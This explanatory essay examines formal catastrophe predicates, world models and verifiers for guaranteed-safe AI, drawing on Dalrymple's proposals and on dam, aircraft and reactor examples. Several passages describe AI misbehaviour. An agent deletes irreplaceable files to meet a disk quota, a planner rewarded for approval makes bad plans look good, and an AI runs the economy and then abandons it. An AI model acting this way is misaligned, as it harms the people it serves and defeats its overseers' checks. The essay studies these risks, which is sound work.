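# Defining Catastrophe as a Coarse Formal Predicate over a World Model

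## What does it mean to define catastrophe formally over a world model?

A formal definition of catastrophe is a condition, written in mathematics or logic, that specifies which possible courses of events are unacceptable. Some AI safety researchers want to use such definitions to control powerful AI systems. Before anyone acted on a system's plan, a separate procedure would have to prove that, in a mathematical model of the world, the plan keeps the probability of an unacceptable outcome below a set limit. The definition can be rough because it has to cover only what must not happen. The researcher David Dalrymple conjectures that conditions far short of a full account of human values would be enough for humanity to survive.

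Suppose software controls how much water a dam releases from its reservoir. The dam overflows when the water level passes 100 metres, and an overflow would destroy the town below. The engineers define catastrophe as "the level exceeds 95 metres".

A state is a description of the whole system at one moment: here the water level, the river's inflow and the position of the gates. A trajectory is one complete course of events, for instance the sequence of states, hour by hour, over a year. The world model describes how one state can follow another. For the dam it might be a single equation, in which the next hour's level is the present level plus the net inflow divided by the surface area of the lake. The software chooses the release but the weather chooses the inflow, so the model has to allow many next states for each state and action. It can attach one probability distribution to the rain.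 If the hydrologists trust no single distribution, it can carry a whole set of them, known as a credal set. (Uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability goes by the name of Knightian uncertainty.)

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false. "The level exceeds 95" is true or false of each state, and a trajectory is catastrophic if the level exceeds 95 in at least one of its states.

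### Something bad never happens

Computer scientists have worked with conditions of this kind for half a century. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of claim to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His example resembles the dam. One process puts messages into a fixed-size buffer and another takes them out, and Lamport proves that the buffer never overfills and that the second process never takes a message from an empty buffer.

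The exact definition came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside it satisfies

$$\exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, every violation happens at some identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. If the reservoir stands at 95.2 metres on day 40, the first 40 days already refute "the level never exceeds 95", whatever the weather does in spring. "The fields eventually get water" is different. After any number of dry days the water may still come, so no finite record refutes the claim, and that makes it a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is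 the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

This affects any definition of catastrophe that includes the word "permanent". Suppose the engineers also want to rule out the reservoir drying up for good. No finite run of dry days can establish that it has, so "the reservoir never dries up for good" is not a safety property. "The reservoir is never dry for five years running" is a safety property, but somebody has to choose the number of years.

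A limit on probability, such as "the probability that the level exceeds 95 within a year is below one in a million", describes the distribution of trajectories that the software and the weather can produce between them, so it is not true or false of any single trajectory. The catastrophe predicate therefore applies to individual trajectories, while the safety specification, the full formal statement that the system has to satisfy, applies to the system. Accordingly, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use "safety" more broadly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* than Alpern and Schneider do, to cover the most important requirements of correct behaviour whatever their logical form.

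### A condition to meet or a score to raise

Much of AI research instead states goals as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a number to each step, and the system learns to maximise the expected sum, usually with later steps discounted. The dam's designer could award a point for each unit of electricity and deduct 1,000 points when the level passes 95. But a plan that earns 1,001 extra points by crossing 95 would then score higher than one that stays below it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the penalty for a crossing one year ahead shrinks to about 26 points. A yes-or-no condition sets no amount of electricity that offsets a crossing.

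A larger penalty does not fully remove the difference. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the instruction "maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold". It proves that no single reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the current state and action, ranks all possible policies in the order this instruction implies. The exceptions are when the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold fails to separate any policies. The result concerns only the ranking of every policy; for any one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to order the second-best policies correctly.

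Temporal logic is one language for conditions on trajectories. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the dam's requirement becomes "always, the level is at most 95". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives such a formula the value 1 on a trajectory where it holds and 0 on one where it fails. The formula's expected value is therefore the probability that it holds, which gives a single number for the whole system. The paper compares 17 formalisms and shows that temporal logic can express some tasks that reward machines (rewards equipped with a memory) cannot, and vice versa.

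Dalrymple and colleagues also prefer conditions because their approach requires a specification that a system can, at least in principle, satisfy completely. This is meant to relieve the pressure to optimise. If the software earned more reward the lower the water stood, it could increase its reward by draining the lake. The condition "at most 95" is already satisfied at 94 metres, and lowering the water to 60 does not satisfy it any better. The software will still maximise something, presumably electricity, but within that limit.

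### Coarse is not the same as conservative

A coarse definition draws few distinctions. For example, "the level exceeds 95" is true of both a brief rise to 95.1 metres during a test and a flood that sweeps the town away. A conservative definition includes every truly catastrophic trajectory, but also some harmless ones.

Let $K$ be the set of truly catastrophic trajectories and $C$ the set that the predicate marks as catastrophic. The predicate is conservative if $K \subseteq C$. A trajectory in $K$ but not in $C$ is a loophole. The drawback of caution is that the system also has to avoid the trajectories in $C$ but not in $K$, even though they would not be catastrophic.

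| What happens at the dam | Truly catastrophic (in $K$)? | Marked (in $C$)? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level peaks at 90 and falls | No | No | Correctly allowed |
| The level peaks at 97 and falls | No | Yes | Price of caution |
| The level reaches 101 and the dam overflows | Yes | Yes | Correctly forbidden |
| At 85 metres the gates open fully and the release floods the town | Yes | No | Loophole |

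If overflow were the only disaster, the definition would be conservative, because any water level above 100 metres is also above 95. Safety engineers routinely build in margins like these five metres. In the hazard analysis taught by Thomas (2013), a level above 95 metres is a hazard, meaning a state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions, and the overflow is the accident.

The last row breaks the inclusion because the town floods although the level never comes near 95. The wall might also give way at 80 metres after an earthquake. The definition is very coarse, but it is not conservative. Coarseness doesn't cause the gap, because a much finer list of separate limits for every season and every gate could also miss the earthquake. "The level exceeds 105" would be equally coarse and would fail even against overflow.

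Dalrymple and colleagues describe conservative predicates as sufficient but not necessary for safety. Sufficiency is hard to establish because nobody has written $K$ down in a formal language. Anybody who had could use $K$ itself as the predicate and would not need $C$. The claim that $K$ lies inside $C$ therefore compares a formal object with a human judgement, and no theorem inside the model can settle it.

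### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They trace this division to a problem-solving program from 1961.

A world model lets an engineer restrict outcomes, in this case what happens to the water. Without one, the engineer can restrict only the software's outputs, for example by forbidding it to open a gate more than two metres. Formally, the model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. It should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate the real system, meaning that it allows everything the system can do and possibly more. A cautious model of the river would allow any inflow up to the largest flood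 that hydrologists consider physically possible, without predicting which inflow will occur.

The safety specification defines what is acceptable. It assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) and a world model. For the dam, that value could be the probability that the water stays at or below 95 metres for a year. The specification also includes the tolerated level of risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. A town council can debate a level such as one in a million per year without reading any code.

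The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds the specification's value for the given policy and world model, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. The strongest output is a proof that others can check. Weaker ones include a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges with more computation. The policy can be produced by any method. For example, the gate controller may be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as someone can establish its effect on the water in the model.

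For an AI system acting in the open world, all of this was a research programme when its authors described it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) adopt the same three parts, treat harm as a yes-or-no event, and call it an open question whether and how the programme can be carried out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems would behave.

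### Where the risk remains

Suppose the verifier succeeds and proves that, in the model, the probability of $C$ is at most $\beta$. What follows about the town? Every truly catastrophic trajectory is either one that the predicate marks or a loophole, so in the real world

$$P(K) \;\le\; P(C) + P(K \setminus C) \;\le\; \beta + \delta + \lambda.$$

Here $\delta$ is the error of the world model, the largest amount by which the real probability of $C$ can exceed the modelled probability, and $\lambda$ is the real probability of a loophole. A proof can make $\beta$ arbitrarily small. But if $\beta$ is one in a million, $\delta$ is one in ten thousand and $\lambda$ is one in a thousand, the total is about 1.1 in a thousand, and a proof with $\beta = 0$ would barely change it.

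In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) similarly argue that a scientific risk estimate is conditional on its argument being sound. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They divide the possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistaken calculations. A machine-checked proof mainly addresses mistaken calculations, while inadequate theories and models fall under $\delta$. Their scheme has no counterpart to $\lambda$, presumably because a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact needs no careful definition.

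The error of the world model grows with time. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The dam's model takes 8,760 hourly steps in a year, so an error rate of one in a million per step allows a gap of up to almost 0.9 per cent. To keep the gap to one in a million, the engineers would need an error rate of about one in nine billion per step. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) includes a lemma on the same effect, under the name "error amplification". The lemma uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. This distance is also an upper bound on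 $\delta$.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) designs controllers using a simple model of a small wheeled robot, then tests them in a detailed simulator with random disturbances, which stands in for reality. A controller designed to allow for a gap between model and simulator, but not for randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. When the design instead included a bound on the average gap for every position and command, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. But the formal guarantee covers only the robot's average path and holds with a confidence of about 96 per cent, and collecting the data for a system with three variables took nearly nine hours. A one-in-a-million bound calculated using a model certified only to that standard would mean little.

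The alternative is to widen the model until it very probably contains the truth. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this with $N$ sampled comparisons. The range of possible behaviour in their widened model includes the real system's with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, at a confidence of $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$. At 95 per cent confidence, an $\epsilon$ of one per cent requires about 300 samples, and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million requires about three million. The samples must all be drawn from the conditions that the system will meet in use. Bengio and colleagues instead weigh many candidate models against the data and rely on a cautious model among the plausible ones. Their bound holds only if the true model is among the candidates from the start.

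No comparable procedure exists for $\lambda$, because the set $K$ is not in the model. People can search for disasters that the predicate misses and enlarge $C$ when they find one, but there is no point at which they can know the search is complete. The term $\lambda$ also depends on the other terms. If the engineers lower the limit from 95 metres to 90, overflow becomes less likely, but the software has to release more water ahead of every storm. This makes the flood through the open gates, which the definition does not cover, more likely.

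## Why might a coarse definition be enough without a full account of human values?

Anyone who relies on a coarse definition of catastrophe needs some reason to believe it has no loopholes. AI researchers first considered much smaller harms. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent whose user tells it to reduce disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

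Weld and Etzioni let the user add a constraint, dont-disturb($C$), where $C$ is a logical sentence such as "file $f$ is on tape or still exists". Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the plan's $j$-th action, and let $\theta$ pick out a particular file. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every $j$ and $\theta$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta .$$

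Under this constraint, no action may make $C$ false for a file if $C$ was true for it at the start. The agent must copy a paper to tape before deleting it, or free the space another way. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni preferred such constraints to a utility function, which ranks every state of the world, because a planner with a ranking may have to examine every plan to find the best one. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any of them.

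The user still has to specify $C$. The agent is also assumed to have complete information and to be the only cause of change in its world. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is then consistent, because an agent that does nothing violates none of them.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) describes a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. He relies on an "oracle", such as a human quality analyst, to identify catastrophes without a written definition. During training, the oracle reviews transcripts of what the agent observed and did, and labels the catastrophic ones. The oracle should apply the label only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations. A human can do this for weak systems, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive, so Christiano calls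 for a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), wants a written definition, and one that covers the survival of humanity. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means "concerning duties and prohibitions") is that there are features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ of finite trajectories in a world model, each with values in $(-\infty, 0]$, such that

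- humans can understand the features;
- people can be reasonably confident that, if all the features are near 0, existential safety is highly probable;
- bringing all of them to 0 is feasible with high probability, using scientifically accessible technologies.

Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity neither dies out nor suffers a comparably irreversible disaster. For the dam, a suitable feature would be $f = \min(0,\, 95 - h)$, where $h$ is the highest water level, in metres, on the trajectory. So $f$ is 0 if the level never exceeds 95 metres and −2 if it peaks at 97. The catastrophe predicate is then $f < 0$.

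Dalrymple finds it plausible that some property $Q$ of trajectories lies strictly between two extremes:

$$\text{all principles that ideal human values would endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not everyone is killed}.$$

He uses "ideal human values" to mean what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. This idea comes from an older proposal in AI safety called coherent extrapolated volition.

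$Q$ implies survival, so if $Q$ holds, at least the worst outcome does not occur. The ideal principles imply $Q$, so a trajectory that violates $Q$ would also violate some principle that people would endorse on reflection. This makes the restriction acceptable, because enforcing $Q$ would never block a future that satisfies all of those principles. It also makes $Q$ a weaker requirement than the full set of human values, which is why there is some hope of writing it down.

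A cautious $Q$ will probably not satisfy the step from ideal principles exactly, because any safety margin, like the dam's five metres, forbids some things that ideal principles would allow. It therefore gives up some benefits. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, quotes him accepting one such loss. Under his favoured candidate for $Q$, respect for the boundaries of persons, the system could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer.

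The main reason to expect that a rough prohibition might be enough is that forbidding too much is a less serious mistake than forbidding too little. Suppose somebody writes a score for everything people value and forgets privacy. A system that maximises the score will give up any amount of privacy for a small gain elsewhere. Giving privacy too much weight would also distort the system's choices. But a prohibition that is too broad mostly makes the system less useful, so its drafters can be imprecise as long as they err towards forbidding.

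### Testing the premises

Laid out as an argument, the case for a coarse definition has four premises:

1. There is a property $Q$ that people can understand.
2. If $Q$ holds, humanity very probably survives.
3. Some achievable plan satisfies $Q$.
4. $Q$ has to hold only until somebody solves the harder problem of human values.

Some of these would be easy to satisfy by giving up others. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post remarked that if the AI had no critical tasks to perform, "a sponge would do". A sponge would harm nobody, but it would leave humanity exposed to AI that other people build. Dalrymple's system is supposed to end that exposure, which he calls the acute risk period, so the same $Q$ has to be strict enough to protect human survival and loose enough to allow a very ambitious task.

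**Can people understand the definition?** A commenter pointed out to Dalrymple that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple hopes the right concepts will prove surprisingly compact. He also points to Google's several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. But Google's engineers also learn about their mistakes when the software fails in use, and nobody can debug a definition of human extinction that way. His optimism about compactness came largely from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's mathematical work on boundaries. In a later comment, he called boundaries his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency" and said he would welcome a better idea.

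**Is it enough for survival?** Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that a listener who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. This works because loud music damages the ear through a single measurable quantity, and because doctors have seen many damaged ears. The ways of killing everyone share no such quantity. A pathogen, a war and a collapse of the food supply would each seem to need its own limit, and $Q$ has to include all of them. If there were fifty separate routes to catastrophe and the drafters had an independent 99 per cent chance of covering each one, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of covering all fifty. A broad condition can close many routes at once, which is another reason to prefer coarse conditions to fine ones.

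*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* denies that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. It gives the example of an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everybody dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundaries. A participant in the discussion replied that the AI had in effect promised its support, and that breaking a promise also violates a boundary, which extends the rule to cover this case. The example counts against one candidate for $Q$, but it does not show that every finite $Q$ fails, since a rule that people must remain able to run essential services would exclude this disaster.

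**Can any plan avoid catastrophe?** In Weld and Etzioni's world, nothing happens unless the agent acts, so the agent can avoid causing a catastrophe by doing nothing. In a world with weather and other people, doing nothing may not keep the reservoir below 95 metres. Christiano has to assume that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. A commenter objected that this is a strong assumption, because if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for every catastrophic outcome there is an environment that produces it regardless of the agent's actions. Avoiding this problem requires either limiting what the environment can do or judging the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes.

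Dalrymple limits the environment with a world model that contains a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. A plan has to satisfy $Q$ with high probability under every one of them. A commenter on Dalrymple's post explained that the set must be wide enough that every harmful plan fails in at least one of its models, yet narrow enough that some useful plan passes in all of them. The commenter thought that the proposal depends heavily on this step and that, if the idea is sound, somebody should be able to build a toy example of it. Dalrymple reportedly agreed.

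In a footnote, he also weakens the requirement. For a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", only the difference its own actions make to the features would count. This is presumably because people die in wars every day, so a feature that counted all such deaths would be below 0 whatever the system did. But during that period the guarantee is only that the system does not make things worse, so it would still meet its specification if somebody else's AI caused a catastrophe.

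A coarse definition may be enough if it only has to work for a short time. Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple as optimistic about conditions that ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution arrives, but his own post allows the founding coalition to set a time limit of some decades. If an imperfect $Q$ left a risk of 0.1 per cent per week, the total risk would be 0.3 per cent after three weeks and about 79 per cent after thirty years. Kolly and Segerie also warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

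Dalrymple has since changed his mind about how hard the problem of values is. In a 2026 interview with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says that AI systems have learned enough about human values from human writing that further development will probably lead to an acceptable outcome. He now considers natural language the best way to tell a model how to behave. He still plans to use formal verification as a tool. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the British research programme he then directed had already shifted towards general tools for mathematical assurance.

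If he is right, the wait for a solution may be short, but there is also less reason to settle for $Q$. He says some of his evidence is impossible to transfer to other people, and he still puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. A model can also understand what people value without reliably acting on it, and $Q$ was meant to allow a check that does not depend on the model's good character.

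### Why write a formal property at all?

In the discussion under Dalrymple's post, a commenter asked why anybody should bother with a formal property. The commenter argued that nobody has a specification of human wishes in their head, so people can come to trust a specification only by informal judgement, and they could instead apply that judgement directly to the system's plans. This would be close to Christiano's oracle.

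Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is "buggy and inconsistent", varying between people, within one person, and between situations that should count as equivalent, and that it is worse for plans than for outcomes. He compared $Q$ to the law, where increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad things seem to have done much to reduce them. The comparison supports written rules better than mathematical ones, because a court can decide that an old statute covers something its legislators never imagined, whereas a verifier applies $Q$ to the letter.

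I think his case is better than the legal analogy suggests, because a formal property changes what people have to judge and when.

The drafters judge $Q$ before any plan exists, and they can spend years doing so. Under direct oversight, they would have to judge every plan, and a system rewarded for their approval may learn to make bad plans look good. In Dalrymple's scheme, a superintelligent planner is allowed to argue only that its plan meets the specification. All debate about what is good or bad happens earlier, while people draft $Q$ with AI assistants no smarter than themselves.

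People can also use informal judgement to test the draft definition. Dalrymple wants AI services to search for trajectories that satisfy the current $Q$ but people would strongly disapprove of, and he wants several people to understand and sign off on the final text.

A more general argument for formal methods, which RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also makes, is that testing can find failures but cannot establish that a whole class of failures is absent. *AI alignment at which abstraction level* puts the probability that a complex system without rigorous verification contains errors at nearly 100 per cent, based on its author's experience. That is a good reason to verify the plan, but it is also a reason to distrust a long $Q$, because there is no more basic specification to verify $Q$ against.

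$Q$ might also become long, because Dalrymple wants it to guarantee a minimum of good things as well, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. The drafters would have to decide whether that includes clean air or a job. Such questions are much closer to the disputes about values that a coarse definition was meant to avoid.

### Does the plan go round the central problem?

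Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had criticised a related proposal to divide a powerful AI into separate services. He argued that either the services are too weak to matter or one of them is powerful enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. When asked how he would answer Soares, Dalrymple said that the powerful component would be in the planning stage, where formal specifications and model checking would point it at the right objective. He did not mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He thought something more ambitious would be necessary in the long run, but his plan was a compromise motivated by short timelines and slow theoretical progress.

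A participant in the thread replied that the central problem is the smaller one of building a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive real-world task requires, without killing anyone. Dalrymple's concession does not cover this smaller problem. He answered that the world model would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the planner would contribute new engineering within it. So they disagree about whether known science is enough. If the best plans depend on physical effects that the model lacks, somebody has to let a powerful AI investigate those effects before any proof can cover them. Dalrymple expected to have to patch some gaps of this kind, but only a few.

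### Would the plan fail harmlessly?

Three other hypotheses support the one about $Q$. The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can train a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that a group of humans fully understands. The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that a formally verified algorithm could establish high-confidence bounds on a trained policy's performance, using AI heuristics that affect the algorithm's speed but not its correctness. The *time-bounded optimization thesis* is that designers can limit an agent's goals in time, so that even a very capable agent does not make its influence permanent.

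These are large assumptions. Kolly and Segerie report that the world model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, and that Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation replied that simulating even a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Neural networks of about a hundred neurons could be verified in 2017, and networks of a million in 2022, but model checking for agents that learn from reward still worked only in simple environments. In one comment, Dalrymple gave the whole plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

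He nevertheless claimed that people will notice any false hypothesis before deployment, so the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is right for many failures. For example, if the checker cannot find a tight enough bound, the policy is not deployed. But most of the hypotheses can also fail without warning.

| Hypothesis | A failure that shows before deployment | A failure that can stay hidden |
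|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | Nobody can build a model that fits the data and that people understand | The model fits all existing data but is wrong about conditions that only the new plan creates |
| Deontic sufficiency | No plan satisfies $Q$ | A plan satisfies $Q$ and causes a disaster that $Q$ omits |
| Model-checking feasibility | The checker finds no useful bound | The checker contains an error, which is unlikely if people have verified it |
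| Time-bounded optimization | Agents in simulation keep acting past the limit | The agent stops on time but its effects do not |

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis claims that some plans can satisfy $Q$ and that satisfying $Q$ is enough. If the first claim is false, the search finds no plan. If the second is false, the search can still find a plan with a valid proof that it satisfies $Q$, so neither the search nor the proof reveals the error.

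A failure before deployment is harmless only if the AI doing the work also stays contained. Kolly and Segerie note that the plan needs systems very close to artificial general intelligence just to build the world model, and these systems would run for years before there was any proof to rely on.

Visible failures can also become hidden ones. Suppose no plan for the dam keeps the water below 95 metres in every flood that the model allows. The engineers could abandon the project, or they could raise the limit to 99 metres or decide that the largest flood is too improbable to include, and then run the verifier again. A coalition would be under great pressure to do the same with $Q$ if it had spent years and billions on a world model while its competitors deployed systems with no guarantee.

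## How do engineers define unacceptable outcomes for aircraft, reactors and vehicles?

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars already use definitions as rough as the dam's 95 metres. They start with a physical quantity that becomes abnormal before anyone is hurt, rather than with a theory of what people value. They set a limit on that quantity and calculate whether the machine will stay within it.

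### A cylinder around an aircraft

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners. The system instructs the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either when another aircraft comes too close. AIN (2026) describes collision avoidance as the final layer of protection, needed only after two layers involving air traffic control have failed.

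The unacceptable event is a "near mid-air collision", in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft must therefore stay outside an imaginary cylinder around the pilot's own. The definition ignores the type of aircraft, the number of passengers and whether anybody was hurt. It is also conservative, because it counts many encounters in which the aircraft miss each other. Even an Airbus A380 is only about 80 feet high and 260 feet across, so two airliners cannot collide without one entering the other's cylinder. The cylinder does not cover flying into the ground, which ACAS X handles through separate adjustments.

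The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice to pilots from a large table of scores. The designers computed the table with an optimiser that gives a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each instruction, because pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupted them. Its advice is therefore based on a reward, in which enough avoided interruptions can outweigh a small risk of collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead checked the advice against a yes-or-no condition.

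They first worked out when a given instruction is safe. Suppose the pilot's vertical speed is $v$ and ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at $v^*$ or faster. If the pilot reacts at once with an upward acceleration of at least $a$, the aircraft's height gain after $t$ seconds is at least

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v^*-v)/a \\[4pt] v^*t - \dfrac{(v^*-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

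The instruction is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 800 feet per second. ACAS X orders one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and $a$ is a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the order is safe if the two are at least 4,900 feet apart when the pilot receives it. Jeannin and colleagues also allow for a delay, during which the pilot might accelerate downwards at a third of gravity. With a delay of three seconds, the required distance rises to about 14,100 feet. Most of that increase comes from assuming that the pilot accelerates downwards during the delay.

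They then proved that the intruder never enters the cylinder if every instruction passes this test when ACAS X issues it, no matter how many instructions it issues in succession. They checked the proof with a computer program that checks proofs about moving systems.

The theorem assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It also assumes that the pilot starts to obey within five seconds, or within three if the instruction strengthens an earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues justify the straight-line assumption by pointing out that most planes fly straight most of the time, but an intruder's pilot who notices the danger will probably manoeuvre, and may have a collision-avoidance system too. Later proofs, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne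 Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), let the intruder manoeuvre.

The real table has about 649 billion entries, each for one combination of positions, speeds and previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues tested nearly all of them, assuming a three-second delay. In 97.7 per cent of cases, either the table's advice passed or no available advice would have. In the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion entries, the table's advice failed although some other advice would have been safe.

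In one of these cases, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If neither aircraft changes course, they cross altitudes early and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when the horizontal gap closes. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet in the 22 seconds before the gap closes, and they pass only about 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of timing in the table, which the designers then began improving.

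Most of the 15 billion failures are less serious, because ACAS X updates its advice every second and can correct itself. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepted advice that a later instruction could correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million failures, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no available advice passed the test. If two aircraft are already too close, no instruction can keep them apart, so the theorem has to assume a safe starting state.

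Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification, because they checked only the table's entries and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. The comparison still gave the designers billions of situations to examine, many of which they used as test cases.

ACAS X is now replacing its predecessor, TCAS II, on airliners, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The federation reports that the UN's aviation agency adopted ACAS X as an international standard in 2022 and that European airspace opened to it in March 2025. In 2026 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, recommended that the FAA require it on new and existing airliners. The Air Current reports that the FAA has not committed to doing so before it updates the technical standards.

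### The temperature of a metal tube

The American rule for emergency cooling of nuclear reactors limits the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding, rather than the release of radioactive material that can harm the public. In a typical reactor, the cladding is a long zirconium alloy tube that holds uranium oxide fuel pellets. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, emergency systems have to keep the cladding at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* shows that the limit dates from 1974 and was still in force in July 2026.

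The connection between a hot tube and a sick neighbour has several steps:

1. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because its radioactive contents continue to decay. Without enough water, the cladding heats up.
2. Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and it speeds up as the temperature rises. It also makes the cladding brittle.
3. When the emergency water arrives, brittle cladding can shatter. Loose fuel and fragments can then block the flow of water.
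4. A core that water cannot reach will melt. The molten fuel may break through the steel vessel around it, and the hydrogen may explode.
5. If the containment building also fails, radioactive material escapes and people downwind receive a dose.

The rule sets limits at several of these steps. Besides the temperature limit, no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness may oxidise, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed one per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the radioactivity requires.

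A fuel tube at 2,300 °F hurts nobody by itself, and even a melted core may not. About half of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, but the containment held and the public received very little radiation. Under the temperature limit, this accident counts as unacceptable long before anybody outside the plant could be harmed. The limit is conservative only for accidents in which the core overheats before radiation reaches the public, so a truck that spilled spent fuel on a motorway would not violate it.

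The rule also applies explicitly to a model of the reactor, since every limit concerns a *calculated* value. The operator must model enough different pipe breaks, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, to be confident of including the worst. If the operator uses a realistic model, it must estimate the model's uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. If the operator finds an error or makes a change that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, it must report this within 30 days. The regulator therefore expects the world model to be wrong sometimes and has a procedure for correcting it.

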